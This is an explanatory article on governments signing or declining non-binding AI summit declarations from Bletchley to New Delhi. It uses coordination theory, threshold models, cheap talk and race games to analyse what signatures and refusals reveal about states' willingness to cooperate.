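# Signing and refusing to sign AI summit declarations

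## What AI summit declarations are and what it means to sign one

A summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments issue at an international meeting, with a list of the governments that endorse it. Governments have issued such texts at four summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, beginning at Bletchley Park in England. The declarations set out common aims, such as research on the risks of the most advanced AI systems and cheaper access to computing for poorer countries. None of them creates a regulator or forbids anything. The lists have often drawn more notice than the aims. Reuters, for example, opened its report on the February 2025 Paris declaration by noting that the United States and Britain were missing from the list.

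### How a declaration differs from a treaty

For a treaty to bind a state, a representative normally signs it and the state later ratifies it, confirming its consent under its own constitutional rules, often after a vote in parliament. Once the treaty is in force, the state has a legal duty to carry it out, and the other parties can hold it responsible if it does not. Some treaties also set up ways to check compliance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, must declare and destroy their stockpiles and let inspectors in.

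A summit declaration needs no ratification and creates no legal duty. A government that endorses one and then ignores it faces no penalty, though it may embarrass itself.

Summit declarations use different verbs for binding and voluntary commitments. Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 included both kinds in one document, which the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. On chemical and biological weapons, they affirmed the importance of acting "in accordance with each state's obligations". On AI, they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". The New Delhi text of February 2026, in the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is even looser. The participants "take note" of a charter, network or handbook six times, and nearly every one of these items is described as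 "voluntary". In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it.

AI summit declarations often carry no signatures. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has no signature block, only a list headed "The countries represented were". The opening sentence of the Seoul leaders' declaration lists its supporters as "world leaders representing" ten countries and the European Union (EU). The New Delhi declaration lists "endorsing" countries and organisations. Only the Paris list, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is headed "Signatory countries". Newspapers and officials speak of signatories in all four cases, loosely meaning any government or company on the published list. Companies mostly have their own lists. At Seoul, 16 AI firms made separate promises, the Frontier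 AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced alongside the leaders' declaration in a press release.

Being listed as a signatory can still require formal approval. Before the European Commission could endorse the Paris text for the EU, the member states' governments had to approve it in the Council. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February 2025, the Council extended the deadline twice, and every delegation had voted in favour by 19:09 the next evening. Ratifying a treaty commonly takes months or years. The document's subject line is "Approval of an NBI", which stands for non-binding instrument.

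### The summits so far

On the official lists, the series looks like this:

| Summit and date | Host | Text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
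| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | As above | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-organiser | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and one United Nations agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
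| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet | – | – | – | – |

The Paris statement of 2025 is a different text from the similarly named Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, which has far fewer signatories.

The fourth column rises from 28 countries to 90, but the texts changed too, so the increase does not simply show growing support. At Bletchley, governments wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to support a network of scientific research on their safety. In New Delhi, they wrote mainly about access, skills, science and growth, with a short passage on security that favours "industry-led voluntary measures". A government could welcome one text and dislike the other. The declarations have never covered military AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a copy of the Paris statement on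 a site that follows digital policy, includes a note limiting the text to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) counts the next meeting as the fifth of the series and gives its venue as the Palexpo exhibition centre. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

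### Why reports give different counts

Sources give different numbers of signatories for a given declaration, partly because countries can still sign after the summit. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries had signed on the first day at Bletchley, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later.

The other reason is that some counts include organisations. Both effects appeared within a week in the totals for New Delhi, which differ but can all be right. On 21 February 2026 the Indian news agency PTI reported a total of 88 countries and international organisations in *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The minister in charge split that figure into 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February,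 according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is consistent with 91 if it left out the second organisation, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 entries.

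The Paris figures are less consistent. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, as does the Canadian copy, while TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) counted 61. A year later PTI also wrote of 61 "nations" and included the African Union among them, so at least some of the surplus seems to come from organisations. Digital Watch's list has 73 entries because it includes United Nations bodies, a European consumer association, French research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, and it reaches 58 numbered countries only because these two errors cancel out. Such errors hardly matter for the politics of a summit, but they make it harder to compare lists from one year to the next or to work out which governments changed their minds.

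PTI reported that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, so at least some two dozen attended without endorsing the declaration. China sent representatives to the ministerial meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). A missing name is therefore hard to interpret. The government may have refused, it may still have been waiting for approval at home, or perhaps nobody asked it.

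### What others might infer from a list

A declaration that binds no one can affect other states only through what they learn, or think they learn, from it. Describing this requires three terms.

A participation signal is a public act from which others infer whether a state will take part in later, more demanding cooperation. It is like attending a first meeting of flat owners about a leaking roof. Attending takes an evening and commits nobody to pay, but the neighbours still use attendance to guess, perhaps wrongly, who will contribute when the builder's bill arrives.

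A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If an organiser emails ten people the same invitation with the addresses hidden, all ten know about the party, but none can tell who else does, so the party is not common knowledge. If the addresses are visible, each guest knows that the other nine know, and can assume they know the same about her. A published list of signatories resembles the second email, at least among the governments that read it.

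A second-order expectation is what one state believes other states expect, as distinct from what it believes they will do. A shopper who knows the warehouses are full of toilet paper may still buy two extra packs because she thinks other shoppers expect a shortage. Similarly, a government might think a declaration worthless and still care about it if it believes other governments use the list of signatories to judge who will cooperate later.

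Signing or not signing a declaration may change what other states expect, which may in turn change what they do. The first change can happen without the second. If a major AI power stays out of a declaration, a mid-sized country may well lower its estimate of the chance that this power will accept, say, joint testing of AI models in three years' time. The absence matters in practice only if the mid-sized country also acts differently as a result. For example, it might stay out of the testing scheme because it would join only if it expected enough others to. If it had always meant to join, or had never meant to, the lower estimate would not affect its decision.

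The second step is much harder to observe than the first. States that sign a declaration and later cooperate may have wanted to cooperate all along, in which case the signature reflected a policy they already had and did not influence the policies of other states.

### Joining a declaration and joining binding governance

Endorsing a declaration is also different from accepting binding rules, which would require a treaty or an international body with the power to set requirements or inspect. No AI summit has produced either. Readers can easily mistake evidence about who joins declarations for evidence about who would join something stronger. An official Indian release quoted by PTI described the endorsements in New Delhi as "a broad-based global consensus", and PTI itself described them as a sign of "growing convergence around responsible and inclusive AI governance".

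The American endorsement of the declaration at the same summit gives a reason for doubt. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the senior US delegate, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office, used his speech there to reject centralised oversight of AI and urge other countries to build on American technology. The declaration describes its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding, so endorsing it did not commit the United States to anything Kratsios opposed. The speech was therefore a better guide to the country's position than the endorsement, which would have misled anyone who took it as a step towards global rules.

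Italy made a similar distinction on a smaller scale. It voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement but attached a note to the Council's minutes about the one part that might have required some work, a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join the project because it had too few details so far.

A government can also decline to sign a declaration and still cooperate in other ways. When Britain didn't sign the Paris declaration, the prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that the country was joining other initiatives and would continue to work with its partners, including France. Nine months earlier, Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and signed both of the texts it produced.

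## How a public list could change what states expect of each other

The theory that a declaration might influence governments without binding them comes mostly from research on coordination, which is how people settle on the same action when each wants to do what the others do and nobody can give orders. The founding works predate the AI summits by decades, and most of their examples involve individuals, such as shoppers, drivers and rioters.

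### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling gave one of the best-known examples of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reproduces. A couple lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. The husband can't just go where his wife would normally go, because she is trying to guess where he will look for her. They need what economists call a focal point, a place so obvious that each can be sure it is obvious to the other. If both love cappuccino, for instance, they may meet at the coffee bar. A focal point need not be the best option, or even a convenient one, as long as each person expects the other to choose it.

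A declaration could give negotiators a focal point. Suppose two governments want to write joint rules for testing AI models, and each would prefer to start from the definitions in its own law. If both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, each can expect the other to accept the declaration's vocabulary as a starting point. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took roughly this view in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, writing that China's endorsement "establishes a common language with which to discuss shared interests". This helps governments that already want to talk but doesn't give other governments a reason to start.

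The philosopher David Lewis developed Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition of a convention as a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Everyone follows it, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers that everyone do so as long as nearly all the others do. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and some other practice, such as driving on the left, would have worked if everyone had followed it. All of this is common knowledge, but people don't need to have made an agreement.

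Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. Once a practice exists, each person knows that the others expect and want him to follow it, and they may reproach or distrust him if he doesn't. A declaration might acquire some force in the same way. But the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anyone ought to, and without punishing those who don't. AI summits also fit Lewis's definition badly. It requires nearly everyone to conform, but about two dozen of the countries at New Delhi did not endorse the declaration. Four meetings with rather different texts are also hardly a settled practice, so it would be hard to say that a government that didn't endorse a declaration had broken a convention.

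Lewis's account of how common knowledge arises is more useful here. Nobody can think through an endless series of "she knows that he knows", so Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, looked for a public event that could produce common knowledge without it. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened, can infer from it that the others have reason to believe the same, and draws the same further conclusion from it.

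A published list easily meets the first two conditions. Officials in Brussels and Beijing can both read that India endorsed the Bletchley text, and each can assume that the other has read it. The third condition is harder to meet because it requires people to share background information and standards of reasoning. Brussels might take India's endorsement as a sign that it would accept joint testing of AI models, while Beijing takes it as politeness to the host. They would then have common knowledge of the endorsement but not of India's willingness to cooperate. Lewis also came to regret the word "knowledge", because what everyone has reason to believe may be false. A list could lead every government to expect cooperation that never comes, especially if signing has no consequences for the government that signs.

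### Why a public ceremony differs from private messages

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) used the same ideas to explain why societies hold ceremonies. In his central example, two colleagues are on a packed bus, one near the front door and one near the back. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does.

If the colleague at the back can't see whether his friend heard the shout, he stays on the bus, even if she did hear it. If he sees her look up, he knows that she heard, but she may not have spotted him in the crowd. She then wouldn't know that he heard and might stay on the bus, so he stays on too. Another glance would settle that doubt but leave a new one about whether the glance was noticed. Eye contact at the moment of the shout removes all of these doubts, because each sees that the other heard it and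 that the other has noticed.

If the acquaintance had sent each of them a private message, both would have received the invitation but might still have stayed on the bus. Chwe found the same difference in the 1996 US Republican primary. A firm working for Bob Dole made more than 10,000 phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan, and Dole's spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. But a voter who received a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas people who see a commercial know that many others are watching it.

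Governments sometimes exploit this difference. In 1977 Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt, which had stayed the same for decades, and major riots followed. Chwe reports that the government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

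Common knowledge matters less if one side will act regardless. In a variation on the bus story, the person shouting is one colleague's boyfriend, and she will get off to join him whatever her friend does. Her friend then only needs to know that she heard him. Similarly, if a government would join a testing scheme anyway, its partners only need to know its policy, and its foreign ministry could inform them by private letter. A public list should have the most effect among governments that are all waiting for one another.

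A public list can also correct mistaken beliefs about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% thought that most white people in their area did. If several governments privately worried about catastrophic risks from AI and each thought that few others did, they could learn from a joint text that others shared their worry, without changing their own views.

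Much of Chwe's evidence consists of new interpretations of familiar ceremonies, which other theories might explain equally well. He also has data on television advertising in the United States. Advertisers pay more per viewer on popular programmes, and those most willing to do so sell things that people want more when others have them. Apple, for instance, introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with existing ones, so buyers had reason to care how many others would own it. These patterns fit the theory, but they concern consumers. Governments have embassies and intelligence services to find out what others think, so close allies probably learn less from a list than governments that rarely talk to one another.

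### What a summit makes visible

Summits have several features that help create common knowledge, and the simplest is the list of names. At Seoul, leaders issued a separate document on AI safety research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Its first sentence names all ten countries and the EU, so anyone who reads the text learns who supports it.

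Meeting in one room lets leaders see who else is listening. Chwe discusses buildings in which people sit in inward-facing circles, from prehistoric ritual chambers in the American Southwest to the city hall in Fort Worth, Texas, whose architect wanted the audience to see one another's reactions. Leaders around a conference table can see one another in the same way. On a video call, they can't easily tell who is paying attention, so they have to rely more on the published list for shared knowledge of who has signed. After Bletchley, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" and that France would hold the next meeting in person.

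A group photograph shows outsiders who attended a summit, and everyone in it knows that the others can identify them. But a leader who declined to sign may still be standing in the front row, so someone who sees only the photograph could come away with a different idea of who agreed to what than someone who reads the list of signatories.

Repetition also helps. Chwe argues that people who hear a phrase repeated in a ritual can be more confident that others have heard it, including anyone who wasn't paying attention the first time. The Seoul statement refers to the Bletchley summit in its opening sentence, and a series of summits gives governments several chances to notice what the others have endorsed.

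Publicity can also work against the host. Chwe takes an example from the philosopher Michel Foucault. A public execution was supposed to frighten the crowd, but the crowd could instead revolt and free the condemned man, which publicly demonstrated the state's weakness. A summit host takes a similar risk when it publishes a list of signatories, because every government can see who is missing and knows that the others have noticed. If the host had collected the pledges in private, a refusal could have stayed between two governments.

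### How far one refusal can spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. Similarly, a state's participation threshold is the number of other participants it must expect before it will take part.

Suppose ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 joins whatever the others do. Its participation is enough for the state with threshold 1, those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined. If the state with threshold 3 refuses for reasons of its own, such as an election at home, the states with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 still join, but the next state needs four others and only three have joined. The process stops there, so one refusal reduces the number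 of participants from ten to three.

The effect of a refusal depends on where it falls in the chain. If the state with threshold 9 refuses, the other nine still join, but if the state with threshold 0 refuses, no state joins.

In a more closely bunched group, the thresholds might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Again one state with threshold 3 refuses. Three states join unconditionally, which is enough for the two states with threshold 1, the two with threshold 2 and the remaining one with threshold 3. That makes eight, twice as many as the last state needs, so it joins too and only the state that refused is missing. Even if two of the three unconditional states refused instead, the other eight would all join.

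A refusal spreads only where states have no more partners than they need in order to join. In the chain, each state has exactly as many as it needs, so losing one keeps out every state after it. The bunched group can absorb a refusal because more states have joined at each step than the next one requires.

Granovetter expressed the process as an equation, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at or below x. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. In one of his examples, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are fairly close together, only about six people join. Once the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average hasn't changed. It is therefore risky to infer from the number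 of signatories whether most governments liked the text.

The basic model treats every participant as equal, which is unrealistic when some states have advanced AI companies and most do not. Granovetter also considered a version in which people give more weight to what their friends do. By the same logic, a government with a threshold of eight might count the United States as five ordinary states. It would then sign if the United States and three others did, but would need eight other signatories without the United States. A refusal by a major AI power could therefore remove much of the margin by which support exceeds other governments' thresholds.

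Chance can make refusals less damaging. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to gaps between thresholds. Suppose the state with threshold 3 in the chain of ten refuses, but the state with threshold 9 signs anyway because its president wants a successful visit. That makes four signatories, which is enough for the state with threshold 4 to sign, and the rest follow until nine have signed. If the unexpected signature comes instead from the state with threshold 4, the total rises only from three to four, which is too few for the state with threshold 5.

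In Granovetter's model, rioters watch one another and decide in turn, but most governments at a summit decide before the host publishes the list. They respond to what they expect others to do, and only late signatories can respond to the list itself. A surprise refusal therefore comes too late to change most decisions at that summit, though it could affect the next one.

### Signing a text and accepting limits

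Granovetter stressed that thresholds depend on the situation, so a person's threshold can change from one riot to the next. Likewise, a state's threshold may be close to zero for endorsing a non-binding text but very high for accepting costly limits on its AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on the idea of an AI arms race, describes a pattern of this kind, in which every major player professes support for "responsible AI" but delays or dilutes concrete constraints because each is trying to stay ahead.

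Suppose the bunched group of ten, having all signed a declaration, considers a treaty that would limit the training of new AI models. Every state's threshold is four higher than before, so the thresholds run from 4 to 8. No state will join first, so none joins. But if all ten did join, none would want to leave, because each would have nine partners and none needs more than eight. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits Schelling with the general result that the same preferences can support several stable outcomes.

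In such a case, the outcome depends on what governments expect of each other. If every government expects six others to join the treaty, seven are willing to join, and the remaining three then follow. If every government expects only four others to join, three are willing, and each of them needs more partners than the other two. A public declaration could conceivably raise expectations from four to six, and a prominent refusal could lower them from six to four. Both effects depend on governments treating the list as evidence about the treaty, even though it records their views on a much easier question.

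### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

The theory so far applies to coordination problems, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather stay out whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone joined. The argument about AI usually concerns a race between two powers, each of which can hold back or press ahead.

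The numbers below are what one state gets in each kind of game. The nuclear example comes from a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which a state loses 1 by building weapons and takes 2 from its rival if it alone builds them. The other example comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which is about a race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

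| What happens | Building nuclear weapons (prisoner's dilemma) | Racing to superintelligence (coordination problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 0 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both states race | −1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | −2 | 0 |

In the nuclear example, racing is better whether the rival holds back (1 against 0) or races (−1 against −2). In the superintelligence example, racing is better only if the rival races. If the rival holds back, holding back is better (10 against 2). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

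The same numbers determine how much trust a state needs in order to hold back. Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, so a hunter needs to be at least 50% confident in the other. If a refusal to sign a declaration lowered a state's confidence in its rival from 60% to 40%, the state's decision would change in the stag hunt but not in Katzke and Futerman's example.

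Writers on AI disagree about which model from game theory fits the choices states face, and the answer depends heavily on the payoffs they assume. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with no third party to enforce cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on artificial general intelligence, models it as a stag hunt, but only after raising the assumed payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation.

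The most important judgement is how dangerous the technology is. In the forum post's model, q is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, W is the gain from winning safely, and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average, compared with 0 for holding back as well. Building alone is therefore the worse choice when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10%. A government that puts the risk at 2% then faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 20% faces a coordination problem, even if they have the same technology.

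Restraint then requires each government to take the risk seriously and to believe that the other does too. A joint statement about the danger may therefore matter as much as a joint promise. At Bletchley, the United States and China both endorsed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This gave each a little evidence of how the other saw the risk, though neither had to do anything to prove it was sincere.

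*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, and finds four possible situations. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad each state thinks losing control would be, how far ahead one of them is and how much the winner gains. Both states pause without needing reassurance if the expected harm is great enough, and both race if it is small, especially when they are nearly level. In the third situation, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. The outcome depends on diplomatic trust and on how states signal their intentions only in the fourth, which the paper calls "Trust". A declaration would do little in the other three unless it changed how the states saw the danger.

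*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more dynamic model. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is stable but racing by both is not. In between, either can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

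### What common knowledge can achieve

In a coordination problem, common knowledge can move states from mutual suspicion to cooperation without changing what any of them wants, but it can equally do the reverse. If every government sees an important state refuse to sign, and knows that the others saw it too, even those that wanted to cooperate may conclude that the others will stay out.

In a prisoner's dilemma that states face only once, common knowledge doesn't help, because a state that is certain the others will hold back still prefers to race. Common knowledge can even prevent cooperation, as in David Hume's story of two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Each farmer needs the other's help with the harvest, but their corn ripens at different times. The one whose corn ripens later knows that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own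 harvest is in, so she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop.

States are more likely to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can cooperate for as long as its partner does and stop when its partner stops. States can also punish those who defect. But as Chwe points out, punishment is itself a coordination problem, because people usually want to take part in sanctions only if others do. A public list could help by giving states a shared record of who promised what, but only if the promises are specific enough for everyone to recognise a breach. The ministers' wording at Seoul, "plan to share best practices", is too vague for that.

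States also have to be able to detect a breach. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Other states can't tell from a signature on a declaration what a country's laboratories are working on. Katzke and Futerman describe a public statement as a relatively weak way for a state to commit itself, since a state that breaks it loses only credibility and perhaps some social standing. They put more hope in verification, which gives each side grounds to trust the other without changing what either stands to gain. Verification need not be perfect in a trust dilemma, where a state has reason to defect only if its confidence in the other falls below a certain level. The more mutual restraint is worth compared with a race, the lower that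 level is.

AI governance also includes more than the race between the leading powers. Two testing institutes that want to compare results need similar methods, and each would rather adopt the other's method than be unable to compare. This is a coordination problem whatever one thinks about superintelligence, and a declaration that names a common method could help solve it. A limit on training the most capable models is a harder case, because a state that secretly ignores it might gain a great deal.

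## How much a free signature or refusal can reveal

A government that intends to ignore limits on AI training can still sign a declaration in favour of them, since signing pleases the host and nobody will inspect the government's data centres. A government that intends to respect the limits will sign too, so other governments cannot tell the two apart by their signatures. Economists call this pooling. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states judge one another's intentions, describes the reasoning behind the sceptical view, which is that observers should ignore an action that requires no sacrifice because states with good or bad intentions could equally take it.

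The wording and legal status of summit declarations both support the sceptical view that a signature reveals little. A ministry that plans to share data "as appropriate" can decide that sharing was never appropriate, and no court can penalise it. On this view, the 90 countries on the New Delhi list revealed only that they saw no harm in being on it.

The sceptic is right if willing and unwilling states sign equally often. Whether they do depends on what each kind of state gains from being believed.

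### When listeners can believe free messages

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) begins with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm that has a demanding job and an easy one. The firm doesn't know whether Sally's ability is high or low. The easy job would bore her if her ability is high, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if it is low, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability even if hers is low, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

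If every government wants to look cooperative, a signature reveals little, as in the case of the better-paid job. It reveals more if looking cooperative brings requests that unwilling governments would rather avoid, such as paying for a joint testing centre. Those governments then have a reason not to sign, much as Sally has a reason to tell the truth in the other case. In practice, a government may want to look somewhat more cooperative than it is, but not so cooperative that others expect things it won't deliver.

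*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of partial conflict and proves that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose, for illustration, that governments' willingness to accept binding rules is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each wants others to overestimate its willingness by 10 points, and that each can only sign or not sign. Governments above 30 then sign, and others place them at 65 on average, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. Governments below 30 don't sign, and others place them at 15. A government at 20 would like others to place it at 30, so it doesn't sign, because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

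If each government instead wants others to overestimate it by 20 points, the cut-off for signing falls from 30 to 10, so nearly all of them sign. A signature then raises others' estimate only from 50 to 55, while a refusal lowers it to 5. If governments want to be overestimated by 25 points or more, they all sign and nobody learns anything from the signatures.

Farrell and Rabin add two tests for statements about what the speaker plans to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together. Two AI testing institutes looking for a common method are in nearly the same position, because a false announcement would only lead the other institute to choose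 a different method. But if each prefers its own method, they may announce different ones and still not have a common method.

A state's promise to hold back in an AI race is less credible if the state would want its rival to believe it even while planning to race. Katzke and Futerman assumed payoffs for a race to superintelligence in which a state whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore has reason to keep its promise. But a state that plans to race also wants its rival to believe the promise, since it gets 2 if the rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a stag hunt game with the same pattern of payoffs that listeners shouldn't believe such a promise.

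Farrell and Rabin thought he had a point but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. They compared the hunters' talk to two firms discussing a price-fixing deal. Each firm would like the other to restrict its output, even if it does not intend to restrict its own, yet competition law still discourages such conversations, and experiments generally support that caution. In a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always better for each state, a promise not to race fails both tests.

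Listeners can also ignore a message that they have good reason to believe. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium. If nobody is listening, the speaker may as well say anything, which gives listeners no reason to start paying attention. They consider this absurd among people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Diplomats may be an exception if they have come to treat endorsing a summit text as a courtesy to the host, in which case a government that means what it signs needs another way to show it.

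### What a signature and a refusal reveal

In an illustrative example, half of 200 states would join binding governance of AI. Observers can't tell which states are willing, so their estimate for each starts at 50%. Willing states sign a declaration 95% of the time and unwilling ones 80% of the time. The declaration then gets 175 signatures, 95 from willing states and 80 from unwilling ones. Of the 25 states that refuse, 5 are willing and 20 are not.

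A signature therefore raises the estimate to 95 in 175, or about 54%. A refusal lowers it to 5 in 25, or 20%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the same answer by multiplying the initial odds by a ratio. For a signature, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19. A ratio of 1 would mean the signature carried no information. For a refusal, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.20, or 0.25, so even odds become one to four.

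A refusal changes the estimate of a state's willingness more than a signature does, because signatures are more common. Half of the 200 states are willing, so the estimates must still average 50% after the list comes out. Seven times as many states sign as refuse, so each refusal must move the estimate seven times as far as each signature.

If willing states refuse 15% of the time, because some object to the wording even though they would accept binding rules, then 15 of the 35 refusals come from willing states. A refusal then lowers the estimate only to about 43%, and a signature raises it to about 52%. So where nearly all states sign, observers learn most from the refusals, unless the refusals have another explanation. Observers also learn less from a missing name if a cabinet hadn't yet approved the text or nobody had asked the government to sign.

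A government can explain its decision, but an explanation, like a signature, is easy to give insincerely. A state that opposes rules in general would often rather object to one paragraph than admit it. Observers therefore have to compare the reasons London and Washington gave for refusing to sign in Paris with what each did before and afterwards.

A refusal can also carry a risk that a signature doesn't. In the 1870s, the Russian tsar expected Germany to promise neutrality if Russia went to war with Austria. Instead, as Trager recounts in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Bismarck warned that Germany would not let Russia deal Austria a death-blow. The tsar was openly upset for days, and a Russian diplomat wrote that his country gave up the idea of declaring war because of the warning. The warning was only words, but it put a friendship at risk, and Bismarck had little reason to do that unless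 he meant it.

A government that spoils a summit host's announcement by refusing to sign also risks some goodwill, though far less. Others can infer that it objected to something, but they may not know what. A public refusal may even help a leader whose voters dislike international bodies.

### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two ways in which states form impressions of each other, through signals and through indices. Signals are statements or actions whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties. Indices carry "some inherent evidence" because observers believe they are inextricably linked to a state's capabilities or intentions. Casler and Yarhi-Milo quote these definitions in a set of tributes that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

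A signature on an AI declaration is a signal, while the number of engineers at a government's AI testing institute is closer to an index, because the institute can't test much without them. An index isn't proof, since a government that knows others are counting its engineers could hire some for show, but doing so would cost much more than signing a declaration.

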